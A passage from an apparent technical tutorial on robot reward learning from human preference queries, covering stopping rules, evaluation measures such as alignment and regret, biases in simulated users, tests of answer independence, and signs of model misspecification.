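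The penalty for asking a question should include any time the person spends waiting. In the DemPref study, each question took about 45 seconds to generate. At 0.005 bits per second, that wait alone adds 0.225 bits to the penalty, which is more information than the comparison in this example can provide.

A designer will find it harder to say how many bits a second of someone's time is worth, because a bit has no fixed value to the user. The robot could instead stop once its expected regret is small enough. Suppose it must choose between A and B after its questions, and a wrong choice loses one unit of reward. Its expected regret then equals the probability that it favours the wrong weights, which is 0.5 at the start and 0.269 after one answer. A second answer doesn't reduce this on average, because it can at most produce a tie, but a third lowers it to 0.178. A robot that considered only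 how much the next answer would reduce expected regret would therefore stop after one question. It is safer to choose questions by information gain and stop when expected regret falls below a limit the user would accept. With a limit of 0.05, this robot would stop at a lead of three.

### Measures of success

Researchers judge the learned weights in several ways.

| Measure | Needs the true weights? | Main weakness |
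|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true weights, or of all weights close to them | Yes | Ignores what the robot will do |
| Alignment, the cosine of the angle between learned and true weights | Yes | Ignores what the robot will do |
| Regret in new environments | Yes | Covers only the environments tested |
| Prediction of held-out answers | No | Depends on which questions were held out |
| The person's choice between resulting behaviours | No | Both behaviours may be poor |

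Basu and colleagues used the first three in their simulations, counting weights as close if their dot product with the true weights was above 0.9. Alignment figures from different papers are not always comparable, because not all papers calculate alignment the same way. Basu and colleagues scored only the most probable weight vector, while Bıyık and colleagues averaged the cosine over 100 samples from the belief. If all the samples lie 30 degrees from the true weights, half on each side, the average cosine is 0.87 even though the centre of the belief is exactly right.

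Alignment and regret can conflict, as a small example shows. The true weights for smoothness and speed are (2, 1), and the robot can choose among A with feature totals (1, 0), B with (0, 1) and C with (0.7, 0.7). The best choice is C, with a reward of 2.1.

| Learned weights | Alignment | Angle | Robot's choice | Regret | Regret if C is blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.80 | 37° | C | 0 | 1 |
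| (3, 0) | 0.89 | 27° | A | 0.1 | 0 |

The weights (1, 2) are further from the true weights but produce the right trajectory. If an obstacle blocks C, (3, 0) produces the better trajectory, because it leads the robot to A, which is now the best option, while (1, 2) leads it to B.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give a similar example with a car-like robot. Two estimates both had an alignment of 0.98, but their regrets were 0.08 and 0.52 on one route and 0.17 and 0 on another. They also prove that regret can be arbitrarily large whenever alignment is below 1, however close it is.

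That result requires trajectories whose features can differ without limit. For a particular robot there is a simple bound. The learned weights w′ rate the robot's chosen trajectory at least as highly as the truly best one, so

regret ≤ |w − w′| × D

where D is the largest distance between the feature totals of any two trajectories. For weights of length 1, an alignment of 0.98 means that |w − w′| = 0.2, and regret is at most 0.2D. High alignment does limit the damage, but not always to an acceptable level.

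In Wilde and Alonso-Mora's experiments, the average correlation between alignment and the share of the best reward obtained was only 0.41 to 0.45 across three tasks. Reward in one environment correlated weakly with reward in others for navigation and driving (0.44 and 0.48), but strongly for a robot arm serving drinks (0.80). The researchers drew the weight estimates at random instead of learning them, so many were probably worse than the estimates a robot would have after a few good questions. Even so, a designer should report regret over several new environments, including the worst value, rather than rely on alignment.

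Finding the best trajectory for every learned reward can be slow, and a planner's failure can be mistaken for a failure of learning. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced the EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions without training the robot on either. A low distance predicts low regret. Merker and colleagues also avoid planning. They average the true rewards of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights rank highest, then scale the result by the range of rewards in the test set.

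Outside simulation nobody knows the true weights, so the designer needs measures that don't depend on them. One is the log-likelihood, which sums the logarithms of the probabilities the robot gave to answers it had not learned from. Wilde and colleagues note that it is better for comparing methods than for judging one alone, because it has no direct meaning in terms of reward. Guessing at random scores −0.693 per comparison, which provides a baseline. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a related check of how closely a person's preferences between sets of possible behaviours agree with those the reward function implies.

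A robot that selects its questions well tends to ask ones whose answers it cannot predict, so its accuracy on them will look poor. The designer should set aside some randomly chosen questions for testing, including some that show bad behaviour. Merker and colleagues showed their queries in simulation partly because a real robot needs a safety filter, which lets it show only acceptable motions. They cite evidence that reward models calibrated on such motions overrate the behaviour people reject.

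The most direct test is to show people the resulting behaviours and ask which they prefer. In the driving study, Basu and colleagues also asked for a separate rating of each trajectory, which would have shown whether participants disliked both.

### Why simulated people flatter a method

Most simulations of reward learning generate each answer from the same formula that the robot uses to interpret it. The robot therefore has the correct model of the kinds of mistake the simulated person makes, and often the correct error rate too. Such a simulation can reveal programming errors or compare two selection criteria under ideal conditions, but it cannot show that the answer model describes real people.

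The success of rich queries in the 2018 simulations is no evidence that a person's choice and the feature they name are independent given the reward, because the simulations assumed this. Basu and colleagues generated the choice from the choice formula and the named feature from the feature formula, each using only the true weights and the query. They also made the simulated feature answers noisier or more accurate than the robot expected, which changed the number of mistakes but left the two parts independent.

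*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various systematic biases and compared a robot that had a correct model of the bias with one that used the standard noisy model. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than any differences caused by the biases themselves. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a better one further away. The robot with the wrong model infers that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

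The robot can also infer the wrong reward if it is mistaken about what the person could have chosen. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they could not properly evaluate a cheaper one, and the robot infers that they like the packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes the best available answer for the worst possible one and learns the opposite of the true reward. Other errors about the set of options did much less harm.

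Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the model of the person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error, so improving the model is worthwhile.

Recent papers tend to relax one assumption at a time. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies robots that move among people, where collisions are rare but serious. People often give rare disasters more weight than their probability justifies. When simulated users did this, a robot whose model included this tendency had substantially lower regret than one whose model weighted outcomes by their probabilities. This result shows how much using the wrong model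 increases regret, but finding out which model fits people better requires real answers. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) accounts for errors in the features, which arise when the robot cannot fully observe its surroundings. It adds a term for these errors to the usual error from having too few answers, and keeps the Bradley–Terry model of the choice.

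### Testing independence on collected answers

A test of whether the two parts of an answer are independent has to hold the reward fixed. Suppose half of a group has weights H1 and half has H2, and each person's two parts are independent given that person's reward. In the running example, 100 answers would include about 30 each of "A, smoothness" and "B, speed", and about 20 each of the other two combinations. The parts look related only because the group mixes people with different weights. The cleanest remedy is to tell everyone which weights to apply. Otherwise the designer has to infer each person's weights separately.

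The pairs should be ones for which the two models' predictions differ. With weights (2, 2, 3) and ΔΦ = (1, 1, −1), for example, option A is better by one unit, but the largest single contribution comes from the third feature and favours B. The independent model with β_f = 1 predicts that people name that feature 58 per cent of the time, whereas the strict dependent model predicts that nobody who chooses A names it.

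The designer fits both models to part of the data, including a rate of error for the dependent one, and scores each on the remaining answers:

score = Σ_i log [Σ_w b_i(w) × P(c_i, f_i | w, q_i)]

where b_i is the belief about that person's weights from the answers used for fitting. With assigned weights, the inner sum has only one term. Scoring on held-out answers keeps the dependent model from winning just because it has an extra number to adjust.

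Suppose 100 people each apply the weights H1 to the smoother-versus-faster pair. The independent model has β_c = β_f = 1. The dependent model has the same β_c, and earlier answers suggest that people name a random feature 20 per cent of the time (ε = 0.2). These invented counts show what the designer might find:

| Answer | People | Predicted, independent | Predicted, dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
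| A, smoothness | 65 | 53.4 | 65.8 |
| A, speed | 8 | 19.7 | 7.3 |
| B, smoothness | 4 | 19.7 | 2.7 |
| B, speed | 23 | 7.2 | 24.2 |
| Log score | | −120.7 | −95.2 |

The dependent model fits the data much better than the independent model. Checking each part of the answer separately would have missed the independent model's poor fit, because 73 people chose A and 69 named smoothness, both close to the 73.1 it predicts. The poor fit shows only in the combinations, especially "B, speed", which 23 people answered where the independent model predicts seven.

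The next step is to look for answers to which one of the models assigns almost no probability. Twelve people gave a reason that contradicts their choice. Without an error term, the strict model gives these answers a probability of zero, so its score is minus infinity. With ε = 0.002, its score would be −141.3, worse than the independent model's, even though the parts are plainly dependent. A bad score may therefore mean that the error rate is wrong, not that the parts are independent. The contradictory answers are worth reading one by one. If most involve the same feature, its label is probably confusing, and if most come from the same few people, those people may have misunderstood the question.

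The designer should then check whether the robot's confidence matches its accuracy. When a person answers "A, smoothness", a model that starts from even odds and treats the choice and the reason as independent gives H1 a probability of 88 per cent. If the reason only repeats the choice, H1 will be true for only 73 per cent of the people who give that answer. When the experimenter has assigned the weights, giving each set to half of the participants, about 35 such answers are enough for the gap to exceed two standard errors. When the weights are unknown, the designer can only check predictions of the next choice. For those predictions, the model's confidence is 68 per cent and its accuracy is 61 per cent, and detecting the gap takes about 200 answers.

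Finally, the designer can rerun the simulation with a more realistic person, using the fitted error rate to draw the choice first and then a reason that depends on it. The robot should still assume that the choice and the reason are independent. If rich queries still beat comparisons that take the same total time, and the robot's confidence remains roughly right, the simpler model is good enough for the task. Otherwise, the robot needs a model in which the reason depends on the choice.

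### Warning signs and what to change first

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) calls a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters can reproduce the process that generates the data. Collecting more answers cannot fix this, and the robot's belief may keep narrowing around the wrong weights. Several patterns in the recorded answers suggest a cause.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to change |
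|---|---|---|
| Predictions are good in some scenes and poor in others | A missing feature | Add whatever differs between the scenes |
| People often skip the reason or say that none of the features fits | A missing feature or unclear labels | Ask for the reason in their own words |
| The same question gets different answers more often than predicted | β is too high | Refit β |
| The fitted β falls as the questions become more varied | Misfit that the model treats as noise | Check the features before accepting the lower β |
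| Choices and reasons fit separately but not together | Dependent answer parts | Use a dependent model with an error term |
| Early and late answers imply different weights | Fatigue or a changing preference | Shorten the session and repeat some early questions |
| The robot predicts answers well, but people dislike its best trajectory | The questions never covered such behaviour | Show that trajectory in the next question |

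A missing feature can go unnoticed until the surroundings change. Suppose a user has weights of 2 for smoothness, 1 for speed and −3 for closeness to people, but the robot doesn't measure closeness. In the kitchen where it learns, the faster path always passes one unit closer to someone. The user picks the smoother path 98 per cent of the time, and the robot fits its weights for smoothness and speed to match. In an empty room, the robot would still predict 98 per cent, but the user would choose the smoother path only 73 per cent of the time.

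The designer should first try refitting the stored answers with another β, another feature or a dependent model, since this requires no more answers from the user. If no version fits, the designer should look at the question before building a more complicated model of the person. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways of bringing people closer to the model: showing them information calculated from the true reward, training them to follow a particular preference model, and changing the wording of the question. The first is only a proof of concept, since a real designer does not know the reward. Changing the wording is the easiest, but it had significant effects only for some models in some settings, so a designer would have to test any new wording in a pilot.

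The selection criterion should come last, because it relies on the same answer model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) warns that, under a wrong model, information gain can favour questions that only appear informative. It proposes choosing the question with the best worst-case result when the true answer probabilities may differ from the assumed ones by a limited amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) replaces the usual likelihood with a loss function that is less sensitive to errors in the model. In its experiments, this worked about as well as the standard method when the model was right and tended to work better when it was wrong. Both are general experimental design methods that a designer would have to adapt to rich queries. They can limit the harm from an undetected error but cannot supply a missing feature.
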